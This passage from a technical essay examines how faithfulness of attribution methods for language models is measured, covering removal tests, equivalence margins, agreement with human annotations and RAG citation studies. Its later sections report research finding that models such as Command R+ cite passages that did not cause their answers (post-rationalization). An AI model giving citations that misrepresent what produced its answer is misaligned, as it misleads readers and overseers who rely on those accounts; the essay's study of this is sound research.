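The number of questions needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of confirming a tie requires about

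*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) × *s* / *m*)²

questions, where *s* is the standard deviation of the gap and *m* the margin. The example needs about 171 questions, or four times as many with a margin of 0.15. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282 and calculates that the comparison of compressed models would need 2,730 problems for a margin of two percentage points. But that figure gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, and both succeed together only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance overall, the number is about 3,780.

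Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard, at least for compressed models. None of the 16 claims Singh audited stated a numerical margin in advance or included the question-by-question results needed to check it. Singh says the reported evaluations don't support the claims, but does not call the claims false.

### When the test suits the method

Even a properly tested tie depends on how the researchers remove the evidence. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a removal test is itself an attribution method. If the test deletes one word and measures the change in the output, it makes the same calculation as leave-one-out. They argue that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not how faithful either is.

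Their experiment compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that a language model predicts for that position and weights the results by each word's likelihood. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the words outside it with padding, a filler token, and measuring how strongly the classifier still predicts the label.

Ju and colleagues then scored all three methods with three kinds of modification. AOPC is the average drop in the predicted probability after modification, and AUC is the area under the curve of this probability as more words change.

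| Modification | Score | Better | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete important words | AOPC | higher | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete important words | AUC | lower | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace important words with likely ones | AOPC | higher | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace important words with likely ones | AUC | lower | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
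| Pad unimportant words | AOPC | higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| Pad unimportant words | AUC | higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Each method ranks first under the test whose way of modifying the input is closest to its own. Leave-one-out ranks first when the test deletes words, Marg when it replaces them, and HEDGE when it pads them. HEDGE ranks last in the first four rows and first in the other two.

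The padding test is less comparable than the other two because it changes the words a method rates as unimportant and keeps the important ones. That makes it closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, so HEDGE's rise may partly reflect a difference in what the test measures. The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is better evidence because only the treatment of the important words changed, though Marg's lead on AOPC is just 0.013.

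Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to rank attribution methods. That seems too strong if a paper says exactly what it measures. Deleting a passage is a reasonable way to test what happens when it is missing from the prompt, and leave-one-out deserves to win that test. The mistake is to treat the winner as the most faithful method in general. Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out is optimal by construction on two common scores. One is how often the label changes when the top-ranked word is deleted, and the other is the correlation between a method's scores and the effects of deleting each word separately.

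Some newer methods learn directly from removal results. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduce AT2, which starts from the attention weights in a language model. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some are much more informative than others. AT2 gives each head *h* a coefficient θₕ and scores a piece of text *s* as

score(*s*) = Σₕ θₕ × attentionₕ(*s*)

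where attentionₕ(*s*) is the attention that head *h* pays to *s* while the model writes the answer. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. For a new answer, AT2 needs no further removals.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 with the top-*k* log-probability drop, which deletes the five highest-scoring units, and with the linear datamodeling score. AT2 did about as well as methods that run many removals for every new answer, and better than averaging the attention weights. The researchers state that removals were the ground truth for both training and evaluation. The test was still fair, because its examples were new, and AT2 worked about as well when its training examples came from a general collection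 of instructions. The results are good evidence that AT2 predicts the effects of removal, but they can't show whether removal is a good measure of what the model used, because any flaw in removal affects the training and the test alike.

The AT2 paper also includes a test that doesn't rely on probability drops. The researchers kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the model answer questions from HotpotQA again. The answers improved, which shows that AT2 finds useful passages but not that the model had used those passages for its first answer.

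Human annotators have no such training. If AT2 beat gold evidence in a removal test, part of its advantage would come from having learned how this kind of removal affects this model. To measure that part, one could test both selections with a removal procedure AT2 had not learned from, such as replacing passages with unrelated text of the same length.

### Unnatural inputs

A common objection to removal tests is that deletion creates text unlike anything in the model's training data. A fall in confidence might then come from the strange input rather than the missing information. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. The test removes the only word by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. The model never saw a mask token while learning the task, so its prediction for this input depends largely on chance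 factors such as the random starting values of its parameters. The test still uses this prediction to score every word.

They also removed the same random words from texts in five ways, including deleting them, masking them and setting their numerical representations to zero. In some cases, accuracy differed between these methods by more than ten percentage points. Since the missing words were the same, the removal method must have caused the difference.

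This kind of damage cancels out of the gap to gold only if it affects both selections equally. Annotators often mark whole sentences, whereas many methods pick scattered words. Suppose the lost information lowers the log probability by 3.0 when the gold sentence is removed and by 2.3 when the method's words are removed. If the broken text that remains lowers it by a further 0.1 and 0.8 respectively, both drops are 3.1, and the method appears to tie with gold because it left the text in worse shape.

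#### Natural replacements

One reply is to replace the evidence with other natural text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) masks the words that a method ranks highest, starting with the top 10% of tokens and going up to 50%. A second language model, the editor, then fills the gaps so that the text fits a different label. A method scores well if the editor can change the classifier's prediction by rewriting only a few tokens.

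To check how natural the results were, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as unusual if the classifier found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. With a general-purpose version of Gemma-2b and film-review snippets, 20% to 81% of texts were unusual after deletion, 93% to 99% with mask tokens and 1% to 11% with the editors. Rankings of the attribution methods were also similar across the three editors, while those from deletion and masking agreed poorly. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, every kind of removal produced almost no unusual texts. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that the text was natural.

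An editor that changes "great" to "awful" removes evidence for a positive label and adds evidence for a negative one, so this test measures something different from the drop caused by removing words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may also exploit shortcuts in the classifier. Natural text doesn't guarantee a clear result either. On news articles, with the general-purpose Gemma, no attribution method consistently beat choosing words at random.

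#### Soft masking

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft masking, a gentler form of removal. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and they set a random share of these numbers to zero, in proportion to the token's score. For a token with a score of 0.8, the comprehensiveness test erases about 80% of the list. They checked how often each test ranked a real attribution method above random scores. Soft masking raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, though even the best figure is only slightly above one half.

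Soft masking introduced its own bias. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words in the sufficiency test. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while several gradient-based methods kept only 18 to 21. Random scores therefore got a better sufficiency result, 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power, chosen separately for each text and method so that all methods keep the same expected share of words.

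After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models Huang and Chan tested. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring. With Mistral, random scores averaged 0.499, which is within the real methods' range of 0.490 to 0.520. Huang and Chan also accept that partly erased tokens may still be unlike natural text.

This reply does little for human evidence. An annotator either marks a word or doesn't, so each word scores 1 or 0, and soft masking either erases it completely or leaves it unchanged. Raising these scores to a power doesn't change them. Unless several annotators supply graded marks, the comparison would use soft masking for the method's evidence but ordinary removal for the gold evidence.

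#### Training on incomplete inputs

Another reply is to train the model on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on the original texts together with copies that had most of their words randomly removed. Average accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points, and the models handled missing words much better. Comprehensiveness scores also fell sharply. On the yes-or-no questions, the score for the best selections that random search found fell from 56 to 32 points.

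Some of the original 56 points may therefore have come from the unfamiliar input. But the retrained models had also learned to answer from whatever text remained, which would lower the score even if the original score had been accurate. Because retraining produces a different model, the experiment can't separate these two explanations for the original model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* builds the idea into the main training of a language model, Steerling-8B. The model is trained to reconstruct text in which random tokens are masked, so the mask token is a normal part of its input, as the paper's definition of faithfulness requires. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This approach doesn't help with models trained only to predict the next token of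 complete text. Even for a model trained with masking, an input with a whole passage missing may still be unusual, because the gaps in its training text were scattered.

Familiarity with masks also does nothing about redundancy, because a model that handles missing text well will simply answer from the copy that remains.

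## Whether agreement with annotations shows faithfulness

Removal tests alter the input, and a method can do well on them just by resembling the test. Agreement with human annotations avoids both problems, but it shows that a method is faithful only if the model relied on the text that annotators marked.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The annotators marked the evidence for the answer.
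2. The model used that evidence to produce the answer.
3. The method selected that evidence.
4. Therefore, the method reports what the model used.

The first premise is assumed, and an agreement score measures how far the third is true. The score doesn't test the second premise (the use premise), because it is calculated only from the method's selection and the annotator's. In the Eiffel Tower example, a method that picked passage A would agree perfectly with the annotator, although deleting passage B lowers the probability of "1889" five times as much as deleting passage A does.

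Researchers often rely on this argument without stating it. Ju and colleagues describe a 2018 paper in which Murdoch and colleagues compared several methods on the words "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. Murdoch and colleagues preferred their own method because only it scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, as a person would. But the classifier might have ignored "used to be" and detected the complaint from another sentence, in which case a score of zero for "used to be" would have been faithful.

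### A model that often didn't need the question

One defense of the use premise is that a model can't answer well without the evidence that people need. Ju and colleagues tested this on RACE, a large dataset of multiple-choice questions about documents. They trained a BERT model that answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. They then replaced every question with an empty string, so the same model saw only the document and the answer options.

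The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. Random choice among four options, as in the paper's example, would match it 25% of the time. In most of the unchanged cases, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1. People usually need the question, so an annotator would probably mark its key words. A method that gave those words scores near zero would disagree with the annotator but might describe this model accurately.

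Scoring only the correct answers doesn't solve the problem. Without seeing any question, the model kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones, so it would have been right at least 45% of the time. The difference may only reflect confidence, since models tend to be more confident when they are right, and confident answers are harder to change. Either way, a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model needed the information a person would need.

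The experiment shows what the model can do without the question, but the model may still read the question when it is there and fall back on other clues when it isn't. Ju and colleagues also didn't check how well people do without the question. In their printed example, the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent", so a reader can guess that the question is about somebody's attitude.

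BERT is also an old and fairly weak model, but newer models often fail to use the evidence that annotators marked too. In Yuan and colleagues' study of long documents, three models still gave most of their correct answers when the researchers covered the marked region.

### How a faithful method can lose

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with one marked passage, and the model relies on exactly one passage for each answer. It relies on the marked passage in 70 cases and on a different one in the other 30. Three methods might then score as follows:

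| What the method does | Agreement with annotators | Selections that match what the model used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always reports the passage the model used | 70% | 100% |
| Finds the passage that best supports the answer, without consulting the model | 100% | 70% |
| Picks the marked passage in 40 of the 70 cases where the model used it and in all 30 where it didn't | 70% | 40% |

The perfectly faithful method scores lower on agreement than a method that uses no information from the model. If developers adjusted the faithful method until it agreed with annotators 80% of the time, at least ten of its reports would become wrong.

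The third method has the same agreement as the first but is right far less often. In general, if a method agrees with annotators in a share *a* of cases and the model uses the marked evidence in a share *u*, the share of correct selections lies between

*a* + *u* − 1 (or zero, if this is negative) and 1 − |*a* − *u*|

If *a* and *u* are both 70%, the range is 40% to 100%. If nobody has measured *u*, the share of correct selections could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even when agreement is 90%.

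Real models can use several passages to different degrees, so the true share is rarely this well defined. The reversal can still happen whenever a model often uses something other than the marked evidence and a competing method is good at finding what people would mark.

### Matching annotators without consulting the model

Systems that find supporting text without using the model agree with annotators about as well as methods that do use it. One example is the comparison with MIRAGE, the gradient-based method that Qi and colleagues present as faithful.

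They compared MIRAGE with TRUE, a separate model with 11 billion parameters that judges whether one text supports another. TRUE received the question, the document and the answer in English translation, but no information about how the original model had produced the answer. The table shows how often each system agreed with the annotators, averaged over five languages:

| System | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
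| TRUE, with machine translation | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top three tokens | 79.0% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 5% of tokens | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top three tokens | 84.8% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top 5% of tokens | 86.7% |

Qi and colleagues don't accept systems like TRUE as explanations of the model. Yet TRUE had 84.2% agreement with the annotators, slightly more than the 83.4% for uncalibrated MIRAGE. If TRUE isn't faithful despite that agreement, MIRAGE's agreement can't show that MIRAGE is faithful.

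Calibration means choosing the threshold above which an answer token counts as dependent on the documents. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best agreement with human annotations on 142 separate examples. With the top 5% of tokens, calibration raised agreement by 3.3 points but added no information about the model.

The use premise can fail because, as Qi and colleagues point out, a model may rely on memorised knowledge and ignore a document that supports its answer. They raise this as an objection to systems like TRUE, but it applies equally to the annotations, since the annotators also judged whether each document supported the answer. The agreement figures do support the paper's more modest conclusion that a model's internal values can identify supporting documents about as well as a specialised system can.

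### Approximations that match people better than the model

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) compared the same methods with human annotations and with a model's own leave-one-out scores. They wanted to approximate the leave-one-out scores with less compute for large models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

AttriBoT reduces computation in several ways. It reuses stored calculations for the text before a deleted sentence, which leaves the scores almost unchanged. It can also test whole paragraphs first, and then only the sentences in the most influential ones. The biggest change is to use a smaller model, called a proxy, to calculate the scores. The large model still writes the answer, but the proxy measures how much less probable that answer becomes when each sentence is missing. On HotpotQA, the scores from a proxy with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94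 with those of the large model, compared with 0.88 for a proxy with 1 billion.

To check the approximations, Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to find the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores in the large model. They measured how highly each approximation ranked these sentences, using mean average precision over all questions. For HotpotQA, they repeated the measurement with the sentences people had marked.

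AttriBoT could run 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out while its average precision against the human annotations fell by only 10%. Its agreement with the annotations held up better than its agreement with the large model's own scores. These findings are for AttriBoT's methods as a group, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the proxies alone.

Anyone who measured only agreement with human annotations would therefore have underestimated how much information about the large model the approximations lost. With a proxy, this can happen because the small model and the large one may both depend on the sentence that contains the answer, which people also mark, but differ in what else affects them.

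Part of the difference arises because the exact scores agree perfectly with themselves, so any change can only reduce that agreement. They agree imperfectly with the human annotations, so an approximation can gain some matches while losing others. Liu and colleagues describe their methods as remaining "more faithful" to the human annotations than to the target model, but agreement with annotations doesn't test faithfulness. Their main evaluation, however, is against the model's own scores.

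### A probe that agrees better than its training target

The results of Cheng and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that agreement measures faithfulness. Cheng and colleagues trained Jevidence, a probe (a small linear model) that reads attention weights, on leave-one-out scores from 44,747 questions, without human annotations of evidence. They tested it on 3,279 other questions from seven datasets with marked evidence.

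The probe was trained on leave-one-out scores, so if the goal were to report each unit's influence as leave-one-out defines it, the probe could do no better than reproduce those scores. Yet it agreed with human annotators better than the scores did on all but four models, which were general-purpose Qwen3 models that the researchers had prompted to act as classifiers.

Cheng and colleagues examined where the probe's advantage over leave-one-out came from. When deleting a single unit could change the prediction substantially, the two methods did about equally well. The probe did better on documents with duplicate or unmarked evidence, and on questions the model could answer without relying on the document.

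When evidence is duplicated, the probe may well be more faithful than leave-one-out, which gives both copies low scores even if the model read both. But when the model didn't rely on the document, a faithful method should give every unit a low score, yet the probe still receives the full agreement score for ranking a marked sentence first. Its higher agreement therefore combines cases where it may correct a weakness in leave-one-out with cases where it points to text the model didn't need, and the agreement score counts both equally.

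#### Wrong answers

The probe also beat leave-one-out on questions that the classifier had answered wrongly. The annotators had marked the evidence for the correct answer, which usually can't explain why a model gave a different one. For example, if a classifier uses the 2019 revenue to answer a question about 2020, a faithful method should select the 2019 figure. But if the annotators marked only the 2020 figure, the method's agreement score for that question is zero.

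#### The FinQA-CF test

For a more controlled test, Cheng and colleagues took 550 inputs from FinQA, a dataset of questions about financial reports. They proposed a value for the answer and asked the model whether it was correct. Each input had three versions:

- The proposed value was correct.
- The value was wrong because the researchers had redone the calculation with a neighbouring number from the report, such as the same item for another year.
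- The value was just the letter "x".

The report, the underlying question and the human annotations stayed the same between versions. The probe's agreement with the annotations hardly changed, but agreement for leave-one-out was noticeably lower with a wrong value or an "x", in some cases by 60% or more.

The paper treats the probe's stability as robustness, which is reasonable if the goal is to find the figures needed to answer the question. But the same stability could be a sign that the probe is unfaithful to the model. A model can reject "x" without reading the report, because "x" isn't a number. If it does, deleting the marked figures should have little effect on its output, and a faithful method wouldn't necessarily rank them first.

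Something similar can happen with a wrong value. If the model needs a particular figure to calculate the true answer, deleting that figure gives it no reason to accept the wrong answer. The probability of "no" may stay high even though the model used the figure when it was there. The lower agreement of leave-one-out could therefore accurately reflect the model's behavior in the "x" version but result from a limitation of the method in the wrong-value version. We can't tell these cases apart from the annotations, because they are the same in all three versions.

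#### What the probe is for

None of this contradicts the aim of Cheng and colleagues. They want to find the evidence relevant to the question "regardless of the model's output", not the causes of the prediction, and human annotations are the right standard for that.

The paper's title refers to evidence for "model decisions", and its conclusion recommends the method for regulated industries. An auditor who wants to know why a model rejected an insurance claim could easily mistake the highlighted text for the reason, when it is only text relevant to the claim.

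Cheng and colleagues also compared the probe with Locate, a function from the company Perplexity that finds relevant text in a separate run and was trained on correctly labelled spans. On the larger of Perplexity's two classifiers, Locate's top choice matched the annotations on 90.9% of questions, and the probe's matched on 91.3%. The researchers had improved Locate's score by choosing the best of seven instructions on the test questions themselves, but it still reached 81.7% when its only instruction was the question. In this test, Locate received the question but not the classifier's decision, so it can't have been explaining that decision.

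### What agreement can show

Ju and colleagues accept that if a method uses no human annotations, as most removal-based and gradient-based methods don't, any similarity between its scores and human marks can be seen as coming from the model. The argument is strongest for leave-one-out, which scores each unit of text only by how the model's probabilities change when that unit is deleted. The documents in Cheng and colleagues' test average about 37 units. If leave-one-out picks a marked unit much more often than chance in documents of that length, the model's answers must often depend on the marked text.

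High agreement supports the use premise and the method together, because an inaccurate method would be unlikely to select the evidence that humans marked so often by chance. The strength of this support depends on what else could have produced the match.

Agreement with annotations is weaker evidence of faithfulness for attention-based methods than for leave-one-out. A model may attend to a relevant sentence even when its answer doesn't depend on it, which would explain how the probe finds the evidence annotators marked for questions the model can answer without the document. In such cases, the match reflects attention that didn't determine the answer.

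A match can also come from features of the text that almost any language model would pick up. Ding and colleagues got equally large removal drops when they used Llama2's attention weights to choose evidence for Qwen2's answers. Liu and colleagues found that a Mistral model could serve as a proxy for the large Llama model, although somewhat less well than a smaller Llama. Researchers could check for this by applying the same method to a model that did not write the answer. If agreement with human annotations is just as high, it reveals little about the model that wrote the answer.

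Low agreement is even harder to interpret, since either the method or the model could be responsible. Ju and colleagues conclude that disagreement with people can't refute an attribution, and that researchers shouldn't use human annotations to score methods at all. The first conclusion follows from their argument, but the second is too broad. Comparing a method's agreement with that of random choice can still show that a method which never saw annotations has picked up something real. But if two methods both score well above chance, a difference of a few points isn't evidence that the higher one is more faithful.

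### When the inference goes through

Agreement with human annotations shows faithfulness if a separate test, on the same model and the same answers, confirms that the model used the evidence the annotators marked. The test is to delete that evidence and compare the effect with the effects of deleting random text and of deleting everything. If deleting the marked evidence has a large effect and no other text could have played the same role, a method that selects this evidence identifies what the model used.

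Even when only averages are known, the earlier formula gives the minimum share of a method's selections that are correct. If the method agrees with annotators in 90% of cases and the model used the marked evidence in 95%, at least 85% of the method's selections are correct. If the model used that evidence in only 70%, the minimum falls to 60%.

Researchers who have deleted the annotated selections and measured the drop have little further need for the agreement score, however, since they could run the same test on the method's selections. Agreement mainly saves them that second test when the two selections are identical, because the drop is then the same.

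The design of an experiment can also establish the use premise. A system might show the classifier only the selected text, so the classifier has nothing else to use. Or experimenters might plant a clue in the training data and confirm that the model relies on it.

If other tests have shown that a method is faithful to a particular model, its agreement with human annotations measures how much the model relies on the same evidence as people. A hospital could use this agreement to learn whether a classifier relies on the findings that a doctor would mark. Low agreement would then suggest a problem with the classifier rather than the method.

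### Training on human rationales

The concession by Ju and colleagues does not apply to methods that learn directly from human annotations, because such a method can match people simply by having learned what they mark. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) show in *UNIREX* how large this effect can be. They trained a language model, the extractor, to predict which words people had marked. In one version, the extractor learned only from the human marks and was entirely separate from the classifier it was supposed to explain.

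They compared it with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each word over several steps between a blank input and the real one. The table gives agreement as AUPRC and effect on the classifier as comprehensiveness. For the last two columns, the researchers also trained the classifier to depend on the words the extractor chose. CoS-E is a set of commonsense questions.

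| Dataset | Integrated gradients: agreement | Integrated gradients: effect | Extractor: agreement | Extractor: effect | Extractor and adapted classifier: agreement | Extractor and adapted classifier: effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.84 | 0.142 | 0.86 | 0.319 |
| Film reviews | 0.09 | 0.134 | 0.94 | 0.024 | 0.94 | 0.283 |
| CoS-E | 0.40 | 0.216 | 0.76 | 0.180 | 0.76 | 0.293 |
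| MultiRC | 0.19 | 0.162 | 0.72 | 0.127 | 0.72 | 0.135 |
| e-SNLI | 0.48 | 0.308 | 0.88 | 0.311 | 0.87 | 0.335 |

On the film reviews, the extractor's agreement with the annotations was more than ten times that of integrated gradients, but deleting the words it selected had less than a fifth of the effect. On SST and e-SNLI, the extractor's agreement was also much higher, and deleting its words had a slightly larger effect. The difference in effect on SST is misleading, though, because Chan and colleagues ran integrated gradients with only three steps to save time. With 50 steps, its comprehensiveness on SST, which measures the effect of deleting the selected words, rose from 0.119 to 0.265, well above the extractor's 0.142.

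Extractors also need very few annotated examples to reach high agreement. On SST, extractors trained together with the classifier still reached an AUPRC of around 0.75 when only 0.5% of the training examples (about 35 short snippets) had human annotations.

#### Changing the classifier to fit the explanation

To make the classifier depend on the extractor's words, Chan and colleagues added penalties to its training. One of them amounts to

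penalty = max(0, *m* − drop(*e*))

where *e* is the set of words the extractor chose, drop(*e*) is the removal drop for the correct label and *m* is a target size. The classifier pays the penalty until deleting those words lowers the log probability of the correct label by at least *m*. A second penalty makes it keep its confidence when it sees only those words.

In the version with a separate extractor, these penalties change only the classifier, so agreement is almost the same in the last two pairs of columns while comprehensiveness rises, from 0.024 to 0.283 on the film reviews. An agreement score would barely distinguish an extractor whose words hardly affect the classifier from one whose words affect it a great deal.

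This kind of training can make the use premise true, but not reliably. On MultiRC, sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness hardly rose. On the film reviews, the result varied widely between training runs. The researchers also trained the classifier on almost the same quantities they used to test it, so it may have learned to react specifically to missing words. The results apply only to the retrained classifier, not to the original.

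Chan and colleagues also used the human marks themselves as the explanation on SST, with a classifier trained to depend on them, so agreement was perfect by definition. Integrated gradients, with a classifier trained to fit its scores instead, had an agreement with people of only 0.48, barely above the 0.45 for random scores. But its comprehensiveness was higher than that of the human marks (0.292 compared with 0.232), and it was also better on ERASER's version of sufficiency, where lower is better (0.171 compared with 0.249). When the researchers used the words people had not marked as the explanation, comprehensiveness was 0.242, about the same as for the marks themselves.

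Another system in the study, A2R+P, selects words with the help of human annotations and passes only those words to its classifier. Its AUPRC on SST was 0.86, as high as any in the study. One of the test snippets was "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description". A2R+P selected much the same words as people had marked, but labelled the snippet positive. Five people rated how well the highlighted words fitted that prediction, and all gave it a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

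## Correct citations for answers the model already knew

A retrieval-augmented system asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" and cite a passage that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation is correct because the passage supports the answer. But almost any language model would answer "Berlin" without the passage, so the correct citation doesn't show that the passage affected the answer.

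### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate two meanings of attribution. A corroborative attribution names a source that supports the output. It is defined by a test that takes part of the output and a source, and returns 1 if the source corroborates that part and 0 if it doesn't. A strict test requires the same words in the source, while a looser one requires only that the output follows logically from the source. The definition doesn't refer to the model, so if a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it.

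A contributive attribution names a source that helped cause the output. Worledge and colleagues define it only for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. One version measures how much less probable the output becomes, and another checks whether its meaning changes. Suppose a model answers that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers. Under the second version, a training document contributed to that answer if the model would have said "At least 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if the model would have said "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing.

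Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the prompt, deleting passages instead of retraining the model. The answer "Berlin" can have causes in both the prompt and the training data, and deleting passages does not change what the model learned in training.

Gold annotations are corroborative because annotators judge only the text and the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, apply this standard to the citations that models write. Their benchmark, CiteControl, requires models to cite the relevant documents even if they already know the information, because readers need citations to check answers. On questions that take two to four documents to answer, GPT-5.2 cited an average of 87% of the evidence when its answer was right. These citations are useful to readers, but the model may have already known some of the facts.

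### Support and causal effect

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation of a retrieved document faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They use the term post-rationalization for a model answering from memory and then looking for a document that fits, perhaps just by matching words. In their version of the Berlin example, document 1 names the capital and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that post-rationalizes might cite either one. If it cites document 1, its output is identical to that of a model that read the answer there.

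The causal condition separates these two models. The support condition is harder to justify as part of faithfulness. Suppose a passage says that Bonn was the capital of West Germany until 1990, and a model answers "Bonn" with this passage in the prompt and "Berlin" without it. The passage caused the error but doesn't support it, so citing it can't be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition. Under the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg, attributing the answer to the passage is faithful because it accurately reflects how the model reached that answer. A developer would also need this attribution to find the cause of the error.

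| | The passage affected the answer | The passage had no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It supports the answer | faithful under both definitions | correct but post-rationalized |
| It doesn't support the answer | faithful attribution, but not a faithful citation | neither correct nor faithful |

Wallat and colleagues also describe citation faithfulness more loosely, as whether a citation accurately depicts the model's reasoning process, and the Bonn passage would meet that definition. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which builds on their work, describes a faithful citation as one whose document causally influenced the statement. The support condition makes sense for citations shown to readers, who take a citation to mean that the source backs the statement. But reporting support and effect separately is clearer, because "unfaithful" could otherwise mean either that a passage misled the model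 or that the model ignored it.

### The post-rationalization experiment

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and a search system supplied five short passages for each. After the model answered, the researchers took a phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again to see whether it would cite the altered passage for that phrase. The phrases were usually two to four tokens long and stated no fact on their own.

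| Passage that received the phrase | Questions | Altered passage cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated the old phrase in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. For random passages, the 12% is 116 of the 936 answers that repeated the phrase.

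The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. That figure, from the second row, is the rate at which the model cited passages that the researchers had altered, under the condition with the highest rate. The experiment didn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalized, so the 57% figure doesn't apply to them.

The experiment shows that a passage can be cited because its words match the answer, especially when it is on the right topic. The model had written the phrase before anyone planted it, so it didn't need the planted copy. A citation based on what caused the answer should still have pointed to the original source.

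The test by Wallat and colleagues can't show that the answer came from memory. The passage the model first cited was normally still in the prompt, so the model may have taken the answer from there and added a second citation. It may even have used the planted words in the second run. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the extra text doesn't change where the model looks, and that checking this would require examining its internal states. Any change to a prompt can also change the citations, so it would help to know how often the model cites the same passages when an unrelated phrase is added.

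Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with an added control and found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They used different models, so the control alone may not explain why their figure is so much lower. They also tested three search agents trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the base model, and one did so slightly more. This is unsurprising, because the reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model read the answer or remembered it.

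### How memory produces a tie

Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with all the passages in its prompt and 0.97 with none. Deleting all the passages lowers the log probability by only 0.02. Deleting only the gold passage or only the method's passage will usually have as little effect, so the gap to gold is close to zero whichever passage the method picked, even though neither selection explains the answer.

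However, the gold drop could be large if the passages disagree, even though the model answers correctly with no passages. Removing the Berlin passage leaves the Bonn passage, which might mislead the model.

The baseline that reveals a tie caused by memory is the drop when all the passages are deleted and only the question remains. In the table, the gap to gold is zero in every row, and the numbers are illustrative removal drops:

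| Situation | Gold passage | Method's passage | Random passage | All passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model knows the answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Two passages state an answer it doesn't know | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Only the gold passage states it, and the method picks that passage | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

A random passage does as well as the gold one in the first two rows, so the tie means little. Only the last column shows whether the model answered from memory or from duplicate evidence.

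A small drop after all the passages are deleted is a reason to call the tie uninformative, but it doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. The model might copy "Berlin" from the prompt when it can and recall it from training otherwise.

Questions the model can answer from memory can also hide a real difference in the average. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions from memory, and the drop on those questions is zero for both selections. On the other 40, the average drop is 4.0 for gold evidence and 3.0 for the method. The average gap over all 100 questions is only 0.4, although the method falls short by 1.0 on the questions where the passages mattered. With a margin of 0.5, the result could count as a tie.

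Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the gap for questions on which deleting all the passages at least halves the probability of the answer, a drop of 0.69 or more in log probability. Memorised questions have less effect on the share of the distance from random choice to gold that a method recovers. For example, if deleting a random passage causes a drop of 1.0 on the 40 questions and zero on the rest, the share is 67% with or without the memorised questions.

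#### Adding a memory on purpose

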